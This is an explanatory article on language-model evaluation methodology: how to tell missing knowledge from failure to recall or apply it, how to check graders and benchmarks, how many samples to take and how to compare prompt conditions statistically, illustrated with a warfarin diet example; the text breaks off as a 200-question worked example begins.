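# Telling missing knowledge from failure to use it in language model evaluations, including when added context makes answers worse

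## What a wrong answer can and cannot show

To evaluate a language model, a program that continues text, an evaluator gives it questions or tasks and marks what it writes. A poor score can mean that the model lacks the knowledge or skill the task needs, or that it has both but didn't use them under the prompt it received. A developer would repair these two faults in different ways. A safety tester would also draw different conclusions from them, since a model that has the knowledge and skill may fail on one person's request but succeed on another's. The methods for telling the two faults apart draw considerably on linguistics and psychology, where researchers have long had to infer what an infant or an ape knows from what it does.

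In a hypothetical case, a dietitian asks a model for a week's menu for a patient on warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting. The model writes a balanced menu that includes kale, spinach or broccoli on most days and doesn't mention vitamin K. The dietitian then opens a new conversation and asks which foods interfere with warfarin. The model answers that leafy greens do, because they are rich in vitamin K, which counteracts the drug.

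The second answer is right. The liver needs active vitamin K to make clotting factors work, and warfarin blocks a step in recycling used vitamin K back into its active form. Newly eaten vitamin K largely escapes this block, according to the trial protocol *Effect of medication timing on anticoagulation stability in users of warfarin*, so eating a lot of greens can undo some of the drug's effect. Patients can still eat greens, but *Patient Education on Oral Anticoagulation* advises them to keep their diet consistent from week to week. A safe menu therefore depends on both the interaction and the need for a steady intake, and the direct question brought out only the interaction. A model that knows only about the interaction might respond to a reminder by removing every green vegetable from the menu, which is also a mistake if the patient normally eats them.

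Published studies hint at the same gap but don't quite show it. In *ChatGPT and Gemini in warfarin counseling*, Erkan, Rahman and colleagues (2025) gave two chatbots forty patients' questions about warfarin, and four cardiovascular surgeons rated the answers 4.38 and 4.17 out of 5 for scientific adequacy. Chatbots did much worse at planning in *Clinical evaluation of AI Chatbots' performance and safety for total parenteral nutrition* (2026), which compared their intravenous feeding plans for critically ill adults with pharmacists' plans. Every chatbot plan had at least one significant safety issue, and nearly a quarter raised a critical concern. But the two studies covered different subjects, so they don't show whether a chatbot that got a patient's electrolytes wrong would have given the right figures if asked for them directly.

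### How one model gives both answers

Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights hold everything the model retains from training, and they don't change between conversations. The prompt is the request. The context is everything the model receives before it answers, including the prompt and any instructions, documents or earlier conversation. *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) likens the context to working memory and the weights to long-term knowledge.

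To answer, the model first cuts the context into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The weights turn that list of tokens into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A separate procedure converts the scores into probabilities and draws one token, adds it to the text, and starts again. The drawing is called sampling. With z for a token's score, the usual conversion is

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

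where the sum runs over all tokens and T, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can choose. Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that after the last dinner of the week only two continuations are possible: ending the menu, with a score of 3, and adding a warning about vitamin K, with a score of 0. At T = 1 the warning has a probability of 4.7 percent. At T = 2 it has 18 percent. Ten runs at T = 1 would give about a 38 percent chance of seeing at least one warning, and a dietitian who happened to see it might never suspect a problem.

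The direct question changes the text before the answer but not the model's weights. The new text changes the scores, so "vitamin K" goes from an unlikely continuation to a likely one. The same model can therefore produce both answers.

### Six causes of a wrong answer

The menu request is the default prompt, meaning the request under which the failure first appeared, with no reminder or added information. At least six things could have caused the failure.

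| Cause | How it might look in the warfarin case | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty test | The grading program searches for "vitamin K" and misses a note about steady portions of greens | Repair the question, the answer key or the grading, and run it again |
| Fact not stored | No fair question brings out the interaction | Put the fact in the context, or train the model on it |
| Fact stored but not recalled | The model gives the interaction when the question starts from spinach, but not when it starts from warfarin | Ask in another way, or add a topic cue: a few words that name the issue without stating the fact |
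| Fact recalled but not applied | The direct question succeeds and the menu still takes no account of vitamin K | Add a reminder, which tells the model to attend to something but adds no fact, or a separate check of the finished menu |
| Missing skill | With every fact in the context, the model still cannot keep vitamin K steady over seven days | Train the model on the task, break it into smaller steps, or provide a tool such as a nutrient calculator |
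| Disturbance by the context | A bare request gives a sound menu, and the same request after ten pages of recipes does not | Remove, shorten or rearrange the added text |

Failed recall, failed application and disturbance by the context are all deployment-time failures, meaning the model has what the task needs but does not use it under the prompt it received. A team that responded to the bad menu by training the model on pharmacology would waste that training on a fact the weights already held.

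When a model fails to recall a fact it has learned, an evaluator can easily mistake the failure for missing knowledge. Van Duijn and colleagues describe the "reversal curse", in which a model can name a celebrity's parent but cannot name the celebrity when given the parent. An evaluator who asked only the second question would conclude that the model had never learned of the relationship. Models easily reverse such facts when they appear in the context, so the ability to reverse a relation is intact and the problem lies in how training stores the facts. Their textbook also describes a failure of application, from work by Mancoridis and colleagues, in which models correctly define an ABAB rhyme scheme but then fail to write one.

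One wrong answer cannot show which row of the table applies, because it may come from an unstable run, ambiguous wording or an error in extracting the answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis, and proposes looking for stable patterns over groups of items that share the same conditions.

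A bigger sample alone doesn't show whether wrong answers come from missing knowledge or failure to use it. Suppose a test has a hundred menus, each for a different drug. The model's weights hold the relevant interaction for 95 percent of the drugs, the model recalls it in 80 percent of those cases, and it applies what it recalls 70 percent of the time. Its score is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 53 percent. A model that held only 53 percent of the facts but always recalled and applied them would get the same score. Telling the two models apart requires changing the test conditions.

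### Competence and performance

Linguists faced this problem first. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) separated competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of the language in concrete situations. Limited memory, distraction, shifts of attention and slips make performance differ from competence, so recordings of ordinary speech are full of false starts from people who know their grammar.

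*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) draws on developmental psychology to apply the distinction to machines. Babies who drop their favourite toys may know that things fall but have poor control of their hands. Psychologists therefore test this knowledge without requiring infants to use their hands, by showing them a puppet show in which some objects rest on a surface and others float in mid-air. Infants stare longer at the floating objects, which suggests that they expect unsupported things to fall. Other failures do come from missing knowledge, and Firestone gives the example of an English speaker with no Mandarin listening to a Mandarin sentence.

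Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence without reference to human knowledge, as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Performance is how closely the system's behaviour meets that standard in the experiment. They observe that researchers readily doubt a language model's successes but seldom question its failures. They call the error of always reading a failure as incapacity "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks auxiliary factors, which are obstacles that are not part of the ability being tested.

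Some of these obstacles are demands of the test format, and another is too little computation. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental model that can repeat an internal computation many times before it answers. In one test sentence, somebody putting glow sticks in jars had to get larger jars because something was "too big". The model favoured "jars" for the missing word after few repetitions and "glow sticks" after more, although its weights were the same in both runs. A more familiar way to provide computation is to let a model generate thinking, which is text in which it reasons before it gives its final answer.

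Other obstacles are inside the network. Millière and Rathkopf cite experiments by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that learned addition on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network had already formed a general method for these sums, but memorised question-and-answer pairs kept interfering with its answers to new sums until further training removed them. The warfarin menu may fail in a similar way, with a strong association between healthy menus and greens outweighing the model's knowledge of the drug interaction. This is a guess, and testing it would require examining the model's internal states.

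Explaining wrong answers by auxiliary factors is problematic because one can find such factors in any test. Webb and colleagues reported that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, saw scores fall, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the new alphabet, which models did badly without a tool for running code. Both sides accepted that scores fell but disagreed about whether counting is part of the ability being tested, and repeating the same test could not have settled that.

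An evaluator therefore has to define the capability before the test begins. If the capability is recalling the interaction between vitamin K and warfarin, then having to notice without a prompt that the interaction matters is an extra demand. If the capability is planning safe menus from a plain request, noticing the interaction is most of the task, and the model in the example didn't notice it.

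### A conditional account of capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin define capability in a way that separates lacking a capability from failing to use it. Roughly, a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". The quotation marks are theirs, and they do not assume that a model has intentions. A model is "trying" to add two numbers when addition is the best explanation of its output. They propose a behavioural test for this, in which the output should change when a relevant part of the input changes and stay the same when an irrelevant part does. If a model is adding 23 + 34, its answer will change when 23 becomes 24, but not when "plus" replaces the sign. A model instructed to output 57 whatever the question will get the original sum right but fail this test.

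For the menu, a relevant change is to replace warfarin with a drug that doesn't interact with vitamin K, and an irrelevant one is to change the patient's name. Sampling makes menus vary even when the prompt stays the same, so the comparison needs many menus for each version of the prompt. If the greens are the same with either drug, the menus were not directed at the warfarin problem, and on this account their failure is little evidence about whether the model could solve it.

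Discarding outputs in this way can make a model look better than it is. Suppose that only 10 menus in 100 change with the choice of drug, and 9 of those 10 are safe. The success rate among "attempts" is 90 percent but is based on ten menus. A dietitian using the model would get 9 menus in 100 that were safe because they were adjusted for the drug. An evaluator should report both figures.

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge another difficulty with the account. Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get a model to attempt hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet most people would say that the training had removed the ability. One amendment Harding and Sharadin consider, from the philosophy of human action, requires that the model have some other action practically available to it which, if tried, would typically bring about the result.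 I think the lesson for an evaluator in the menu case is that a capability no available prompt can reach is of no use to the dietitian.

### Why a success counts for more than a failure

A success shows that a model has a capability if neither guessing nor leaked answers can explain it, while a failure shows only that this prompt did not bring the capability out. Tests that separate missing knowledge from unused knowledge rely on this asymmetry. It arises because an evaluator can list the other explanations for a success in advance and design the test to exclude them, but cannot do the same for a failure, since any reasonable prompt that nobody has tried might have worked.

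A model that picks at random on a four-option question has a 94 percent chance of being right at least once in ten samples, so one correct answer in ten is not evidence that it knows the answer. Getting five such questions right at the first attempt would happen by luck only about once in a thousand tries. Questions that leak their answers take more thought to spot. "Does vitamin K counteract warfarin?" contains the answer, so a model only has to guess yes or no. Asking "Which foods interfere with warfarin, and why?" avoids this.

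A model can repeat a memorised answer to a sum without being able to add. Memorised test questions are therefore a problem when an evaluation measures a skill, but not when it measures stored facts, because memorisation is then what the evaluator is looking for.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes a capability as a probability of success on a given question, rather than as simply present or absent, and defines two thresholds. Below the lower one, which is vanishingly small, a correct answer is effectively impossible with the current weights. Above the higher one, the model solves the question dependably, and lucky guesses no longer account for its successes. Many questions fall between the two, and there a single correct answer shows that the model can produce it but not that it will do so reliably.

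The asymmetry between successes and failures is one of degree. Millière and Rathkopf hold that both are defeasible evidence, which later findings can overturn. A correct answer can always turn out to rest on a shortcut that the evaluator missed. A failure becomes stronger evidence of missing competence as evaluators remove other obstacles to success. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but that might only mean that they have the wrong vocal tract. So researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim in a human family and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the syntax, and Firestone considers that result a much safer basis for concluding that chimpanzees lack the competence for language. It is harder to say how many such attempts an evaluator needs before concluding that a model lacks a competence, because there is always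 another prompt to try.

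## Confirm that the failure is real

Before asking why a model gave an answer that was marked wrong, an evaluator should check that the answer was wrong and that the model would give it again. Someone who knows the subject and has time to read the failures one by one can do much of this without new prompts.

### Faults in the answer key, the tests and the grader

An answer key can be wrong or incomplete. If the key for foods that interfere with warfarin lists only spinach and kale, a grading program will reject the correct answer "broccoli". It helps if the person checking the key answers the question before looking at the listed answers.

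Coding benchmarks use tests instead of an answer key, and the tests can have the same fault. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects, a model gets a bug report and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Three engineers had reviewed each problem before the set came out in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second review, which began after the best scores had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the 138 problems.

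The most common fault, found in 35.5 percent of the audited problems, was tests that required details the description didn't specify. One problem was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description didn't give, so a working fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things nobody had asked for. One description covered a single bug in a root-finding function, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.

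The 59.4 percent applies only to the audited problems and amounts to about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the full set. Faulty tests are concentrated among the failures because they mark correct work as wrong, and they account for a larger share of failures as models improve. Suppose a grader rejects 5 percent of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one. A model that answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly will have 525 marked wrong, of which 25 are right. A model that answers 950 correctly will have about 98 marked wrong, and nearly half of those are right, so anyone who diagnoses its failures without reading them will spend nearly half the effort on correct answers.

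Passing a faulty test can be misleading too. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve as written. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description didn't call for. The model's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's later release notes.

OpenAI had recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation after a further audit. OpenAI estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30 percent of the 731 public tasks are broken. Some have tests that check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass. Human reviewers named this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of tasks, while a review by AI agents with a final human check put the figure at 4.1 percent. An evaluator should therefore read a sample of the passes as well as the failures, particularly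 before counting how many failures a new prompt turns into passes.

### Replies that stop early or come in the wrong form

A reply can also fail because it hit a limit. If the limit on length covers the model's thinking, the model may use it all up before it writes an answer, and a grading program will record the blank as an error. *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a coding agent, which is a model that works through a task in steps using tools. The agent tried to repair 75 real Python bugs, with at most eight steps per attempt. When the researchers reran 181 failed attempts with the same prompt, 56 reruns ended without a change to any source file. The model declared the task finished in 22 of these and hit a limit on steps or text in the other 34.

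Those 34 reruns are failures within the budget, which matters to a developer who will deploy the agent with the same budget, but they are weak evidence about whether the model could write the fix. The remedy is to record why every reply ended and rerun the cut-off ones with a higher limit before diagnosing the failures.

An answer with a format error needs two marks, one for content and one for format. If a model writes "one dollar fifty" where the grading program expects "1.50", a test of arithmetic should count the answer as correct. The wrong format matters if another program has to read the output, but it isn't evidence of poor arithmetic.

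### Questions that leave out what the answer depends on

The dietitian's request in the warfarin example mentions the drug but not how many greens the patient usually eats. A grader who required the menu to match the patient's usual intake would penalize the model for lacking a fact that nobody had supplied. But it is fair for the request to leave out vitamin K, since noticing that it matters is part of the task. The evaluator has to check, for each thing the grader requires, whether a competent person could have got it from the prompt.

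Benchmarks contain many incomplete questions. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o label 3,580 queries from five datasets, and it marked 18 percent as missing information essential to a reply. "Is coffee good for you?" has a different answer for someone with high blood pressure. When the researchers supplied such details, human judges agreed with one another 3 to 5 percentage points more often, and their preference reversed for some pairs of models.

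A vague question can make a model appear to lack knowledge it has. *Query Disambiguation via Answer-Free Context* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2026) gives the example "What kind of lasers are crystals of zinc sulfide used in?" A model could reasonably name a type of laser, but the expected answer was the part of the electromagnetic spectrum the lasers operate in, which the rewritten question asks for explicitly. To rewrite the questions, one model removed the answer from a background passage and another used the remaining text to clarify the question. On a set of chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard expert questions, gpt-5-mini's accuracy rose from 13.9 to 37.2 percent when it was given only the rewritten questions, not the background passages.

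Clearer wording probably doesn't account for all 23 points. The rewriting model had seen the correct answer, so it could have worded the question to hint at it. A judge model removed rewritten questions that gave away more than the originals, but it may have missed subtle hints. On these questions, rewriting also had no consistent advantage over putting the background before the original question, which suggests that facts in the background also helped. The result still shows that the original 86 percent failure rate can't be treated as a measure of missing knowledge. A cleaner check is to have several experts answer from the wording alone. If they disagree about what the question means, it needs to be fixed.

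### Demands of the test format

Even a clear question tests more than knowledge, because the model also has to interpret an instruction and give its answer in the required form. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) tried to measure how much these extra demands lower performance. To find out whether a model has learned that plural subjects take plural verbs, a researcher can feed it "The keys to the cabinet" and compare the probabilities it gives to "are" and "is". The researcher can also put the same words inside a prompt and ask which word is most likely to come next. The second method requires the same knowledge of grammar plus the ability to answer a question about a sentence.

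Hu and Levy compared reading off probabilities with prompting on six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three from the GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 families. The models had to predict the last word of a sentence, choose a plausible ending (for example, that an archer released an arrow rather than an interview), judge whether a sentence was good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Reading off probabilities nearly always gave the best score, and the two methods agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain continuation of the text. Hu and Levy concluded that failure under prompting is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the linguistic knowledge.

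Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, tested whether these demands hurt weaker models more, as they do younger children. They used 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. They compared prompting a model with measuring its probabilities, and writing an answer with choosing from a fixed set. Models usually scored higher with the easier format in each pair, and this advantage tended to shrink in larger models. The pattern was statistically significant in three of the four areas tested: analogies, word prediction and grammar. The advantage also shrank within a single model as its training went on.

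In the fourth area, trick questions, the easier format could overstate a model's ability. For example, suppose a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The intuitive answer is that the coat costs $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. The easier format, a forced choice, compared only the model's scores for these two answers. Small models gave correct answers slightly higher scores than intuitive ones, but they gave odd answers higher scores than both. The test therefore credited them with correct answers that they would seldom have written themselves.

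Later work found that probabilities are not always the better guide. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) tested 21 open models on grammar. Models under 70 billion weights did better when the researchers read off probabilities, and larger ones did better when prompted. The two methods agreed only weakly on individual items. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Cho, 2026) tested implied meaning, such as the inference from "The movie is good" to "The movie is not excellent". Prompting beat probabilities in nearly every comparison, even though the largest model had only 7 billion weights. A likely reason is that "The movie is not excellent" is longer than "The movie is excellent", and longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities whatever they mean. Hu and Levy's grammatical pairs were much more closely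 matched.

The position of the material in the conversation also matters. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) arranged unrelated words on a hidden grid and gave four open models a long list of words produced by moving from neighbour to neighbour. The models reliably continued the list with a valid neighbour when it was at the start of their own reply. They struggled to do so when the same list was in the user's message, although their internal activations reflected the grid at least as well as in the first case.

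An evaluator should test the same knowledge in at least two formats and report the score for each. If the model genuinely succeeds in any of them, it has the knowledge.

### How many samples a failure needs

If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each draw, the chance that n independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)^n, so a small sample will often miss an answer that the model gives only rarely.

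| Success rate per draw | Missed by 10 draws | Missed by 20 draws | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 90% | 82% | 299 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the success rate after a run of failures. Setting (1 − p)^n to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the highest success rate that would still produce n straight failures one time in twenty. For the 21 attempts used in one study of word naming, the bound is 13.3 percent, and the usual shortcut, 3/n, gives 14.3 percent. A model that fails 21 times in a row may therefore still succeed about one time in seven. The bound also applies to checking a grader. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen failures and finds none wrongly rejected can only conclude that the share of failures wrongly rejected is probably below 6 percent.

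These figures assume that the draws are independent and come from the same prompt and settings. At a temperature near zero, the draws are nearly identical, so twenty of them provide little more information than one.

An evaluator also cannot predict from first-attempt accuracy how much retries will help. The 2026 paper *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* covers 320 combinations of model, number base, operation and number length, with 32 attempts at each problem. In 235 of the combinations, the model solved every problem at least once. Some combinations with first-attempt accuracy between 5 and 35 percent improved greatly with retries. But one model solved no base-7 multiplication problems with seven or more digits in 32 attempts at each. Even so, 32 failures on a single problem are consistent with a success rate of almost 9 percent.

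### The matched retry

When an evaluator reruns only the questions a model got wrong, the model will get some of them right even if nothing has changed. Suppose that out of 100 questions, a model always gets 50 right, always gets 10 wrong, and has an even chance on the other 40. The first run will produce about 30 wrong answers, 20 of them through bad luck. If the evaluator reruns those 30 with a reminder that has no effect, the model will get about 10 right, and the reminder will seem to have fixed a third of the failures. The model would also get wrong about 10 of the questions it first got right by luck, but the evaluator won't see this without rerunning those questions too.

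A matched retry measures this effect. The evaluator reruns the unchanged prompt on the same items, with the same settings and at about the same time as the new condition, and compares the two recovery rates. Running both on the items that were right the first time shows how many more answers the new prompt turns wrong than chance alone would.

In the bug-repair experiment, Ye and colleagues found that an unchanged rerun fixed 29.8 percent of gpt-5.4-mini's 181 failures and 43.5 percent of the larger gpt-5.4's 85 failures. Giving the smaller model a transcript of its failed attempt raised its figure to 39.2 percent. Without the rerun for comparison, the transcript would seem to have fixed 71 failures, but the rerun fixed 54 without it. The difference of 9.4 points had a 95 percent interval from −0.5 to 18.9, so the transcript may have had no effect. The difference fell to 5.0 points when the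 researchers counted only fixes that broke no other tests in the project.

An early look at the data would have misled the researchers. After 46 of the 75 tasks, the transcript had a statistically significant advantage of 18.6 points, but the remaining 29 tasks showed no advantage. Results varied far more between failures than between conditions: 63 failures persisted in all five versions of the retry, and 17 were fixed in all five. Adding tasks therefore helps more than rerunning the same few. The researchers estimate that detecting a 7-point gain would take 106 to 210 tasks with failures.

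The retry has to use exactly the same prompt. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, told the model on the retry that its previous answer was incorrect. The gains were small and inconsistent overall, but when a question has two options, telling the model that its first choice was wrong almost reveals the answer.

### When repeated sampling rewards guessing

More attempts also produce more lucky guesses. Researchers often report pass@k, the share of problems that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) shows how lucky guesses can inflate this score, using a set of probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. Given 8,192 attempts at each problem, a model with 7 billion weights got every one right at least once.

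Some researchers guard against lucky guesses by removing multiple-choice questions before they score repeated samples, as *ProxyThinker* (2025) does. Others cap the number of attempts, and *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends between 2 and 32. But a cap alone isn't enough when there are few possible answers. A program that guessed at random among 30 values would have a 66 percent chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts.

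Counting correct answers works better than checking for at least one. The same program would get five or more right out of 32 only about 0.4 percent of the time, so a model that gets that many right is probably not picking at random. However, models don't guess evenly, and may favour common values such as one half. To estimate that bias, an evaluator can change the numbers in the problem so that the correct answer changes, and see how often the model still gives the old one.

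Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves at or above a stated success rate. Their untrained comparison model solved 14.9 percent of problems at least one time in five, but only 1.1 percent at least four times in five, averaged over five kinds of mathematics problem unlike those used in training. The right threshold depends on how people will use the model. A programmer with good tests can discard nine bad fixes and keep the tenth, so a success rate of 10 percent may be useful. A dietitian who receives one menu and has no way to check it needs a much higher rate.

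## Vary the instruction and the supplied information separately

Once a failure has held up under these checks, the evaluator can change the prompt to see what fixes it. Suppose the dietitian adds "Leafy greens are rich in vitamin K, which counteracts warfarin" to the request and gets better menus. The sentence may have supplied a fact the model lacked or drawn attention to one it already had. To tell which, the evaluator has to vary the instructions and the information separately on the same items.

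### The conditions and their effects

| Condition | What it adds to the menu request |
|---|---|
| Default prompt | Nothing |
| Matched retry | Nothing (the same prompt runs again) |
| Reminder | "Check the menu for anything that could affect the patient's treatment." |
| Topic cue | "Consider vitamin K." |
| Stated fact | "Leafy greens are rich in vitamin K, which counteracts warfarin, so the amount eaten should stay steady." |
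| Reminder plus fact | Both of those sentences |
| Irrelevant text | "Root vegetables keep well in cool cupboards, which reduces waste, so one weekly shop should be enough." |
| False information | "Dairy foods are rich in vitamin B12, which counteracts warfarin, so the amount eaten should stay steady." |

The true, irrelevant and false statements have 17 words each, so a difference between them can't come from length.

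Four of the conditions form a crossed design, in which the reminder is present or absent and the fact is present or absent. Write D, R, F and B for the success rates under the default prompt, the reminder, the fact and both together. Then

effect of the reminder = R − D

effect of the fact = F − D

interaction = B − R − F + D

A negative interaction means that the two additions overlap, because each repairs some failures that the other would have repaired anyway.

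*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) uses a small version of this design with a single question, whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. When the prompt added only an expert role, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never gave that answer in 20 runs. Adding facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway at home, raised the number of correct answers to 6. Adding instead an instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result raised it to 17, and adding both raised it to 19. The interaction is 95 − 85 − 30 + 0, or −20 percentage points.

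Most of that overlap was unavoidable. The separate gains of 85 and 30 points add up to 115, but no score can exceed 100, so the interaction could not have been above −15. Some researchers avoid this ceiling by comparing log-odds, the logarithm of successes divided by failures. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does this for prompts on an easy and a hard set of documents. But log-odds are undefined at 0 and 100 percent, so Jo's score of zero would need an adjustment.

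The facts alone left 14 of 20 answers wrong, so missing information about the car explains little of this failure. The instruction supplied no such information, but it did more than remind the model of its goal, because making the model write out that goal before choosing also gave it more computation. With one question, one model and 20 runs per condition, the difference between 17 and 19 could easily be chance.

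### What the controls rule out

Any added sentence can change a model's answers, so the effect of a fact should be measured against irrelevant text as well as against the default prompt. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, did this with 100 everyday choices that depend on an unstated constraint. For a choice about moving a couch a short distance, they added either "the couch is far too heavy to carry" or an irrelevant clause about its grey fabric cover, matched in length, grammar and position. Stating the constraint raised accuracy, relative to the irrelevant clause, by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and no more than 7 for most of the other models. The irrelevant clauses changed accuracy by at most about 2 points, so these gains came from the content of the constraints.

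Neutral filler sometimes raises accuracy almost as much as the relevant fact does. Using an earlier set of items, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, found that stating the constraint raised Llama 4's accuracy 29 points more than neutral filler did, but Gemini 3 Pro's only 2 points more. Without the filler comparison, an evaluator could have credited the constraint with a gain in Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy that almost any added sentence would have produced.

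Matching the length doesn't help if the supplied text contains more than the fact. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) tested whether models reject physically impossible engineering designs. One condition included a reference sheet giving the load at which a beam collapses, and another replaced it with a formatting note of the same word count. But the sheet also stated whether the planned load was above or below the limit, so a model could succeed with the sheet even if it would have failed to compare the two numbers itself.

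Supplying false information tests whether a model follows whatever it receives. If the false sentence about dairy foods changes the menus as much as the true sentence about greens, success with the true sentence shows that the model can read and comply, but is little evidence of what it knew beforehand. Instructions also affect how often models follow false information. *FutureBench* (2026) reports that an instruction to verify made all five models tested adopt false answers less often on 902 questions accompanied by passages containing those answers.

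Cues need controls as well, since a cue can give away part of an answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) began models' answers with the correct first token. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens, depending on the model. A random first token lowered accuracy in every model. In checks on Llama 3.1, a plausible wrong token also lowered accuracy, and a generic opening made no difference. The improvement therefore depended on the token being correct, but that token also gave the model information about the answer. For this reason, Sok and colleagues call these errors "cue-recoverable" and do not take the correction alone as proof that the model had stored the fact.

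The evaluator also needs items to which the fact doesn't apply. A reminder about drug interactions might lead a model to restrict greens for every patient, which would look like an improvement on a test containing only warfarin menus. *The Model Says Walk* includes such items by changing one detail, for example replacing the couch with a lamp that anyone can carry. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first barely changed its accuracy on the original items, but made it wrongly apply the constraint 5 points more often on the altered ones. Telling DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the most obvious resource was unavailable raised its rate of this error by 31 points.

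### A supplied fact is also a reminder

As the couch items show, this design can't prove that a model lacked a fact just because stating the fact improved its answers. Llama 4 Scout's weights almost certainly encode the fact that couches are heavy, yet stating such constraints raised its accuracy by 16 points. The added sentences supplied little new information and mostly made the constraint hard to overlook.

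A reminder doesn't have this ambiguity, because it contains no fact. If it turns a wrong menu into a right one and chance can't explain the change, the model already had the knowledge it needed. A topic cue is slightly weaker evidence, because "Consider vitamin K" might let a model with only a vague association between vitamins and blood guess the rest. The number of failures that only the stated fact repairs is an upper limit on the number caused by missing knowledge. Some of these may be failures of recall, so a better reminder or cue could lower this limit.

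### Count rescued and harmed items

Two prompts can have the same score and still differ on many items. When the prompt changes, the evaluator should count the rescued items, which go from wrong to right, and the harmed items, which go from right to wrong. With b rescued and c harmed items out of N, the success rate changes by (b − c)/N. These counts work for any task graded pass or fail, such as writing secure code.

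McNemar's test measures how surprising the imbalance between b and c would be if the new prompt made no difference. In that case an item whose answer changed would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The usual statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

and chance produces a value above 3.84 less than about 5 percent of the time. Items that stay right or stay wrong don't enter the formula, because, as *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) explains, they carry no information about a difference between the two conditions.

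The same net gain can be strong or weak evidence that a prompt helps, depending on how many answers change. If a prompt corrects 20 wrong answers and makes no right answers wrong, χ² is 19²/20, or 18.1. If it corrects 60 and makes 40 right answers wrong, the net gain is still 20, but χ² is 19²/100, or 3.6, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

When fewer than about 25 items change, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly, which is why *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* does so. The paper also warns that when two prompts cover the same items, tests that treat their answers as unrelated samples are invalid and less powerful. For three or more prompts, the evaluator can use Cochran's Q, an extension of McNemar's test, to check for any difference among them before comparing pairs.

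Comparing many pairs produces false alarms. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes an experiment with 27 prompt conditions on the same 164 coding problems. Those conditions form 351 pairs, and about 18 would pass a 5 percent test by chance even if all the prompts were equally good. Holm's correction guards against this. With m comparisons, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/m, the next below 0.05/(m − 1), and so on until one fails. Another safeguard is to name the main comparison in advance and call the rest exploratory, as *FutureBench* does.

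McNemar's test also assumes that the items are independent, and repeated runs of the same question are not. An evaluator with repeated runs should average them within each question and then compare the conditions question by question.

### An example with 200 questions

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about drugs and diet once each and gets 90 right. The evaluator then runs all 200 again under each of four conditions: the unchanged prompt, a reminder, the reminder with a topic cue, and a full condition with the reminder, the cue and the stated fact.

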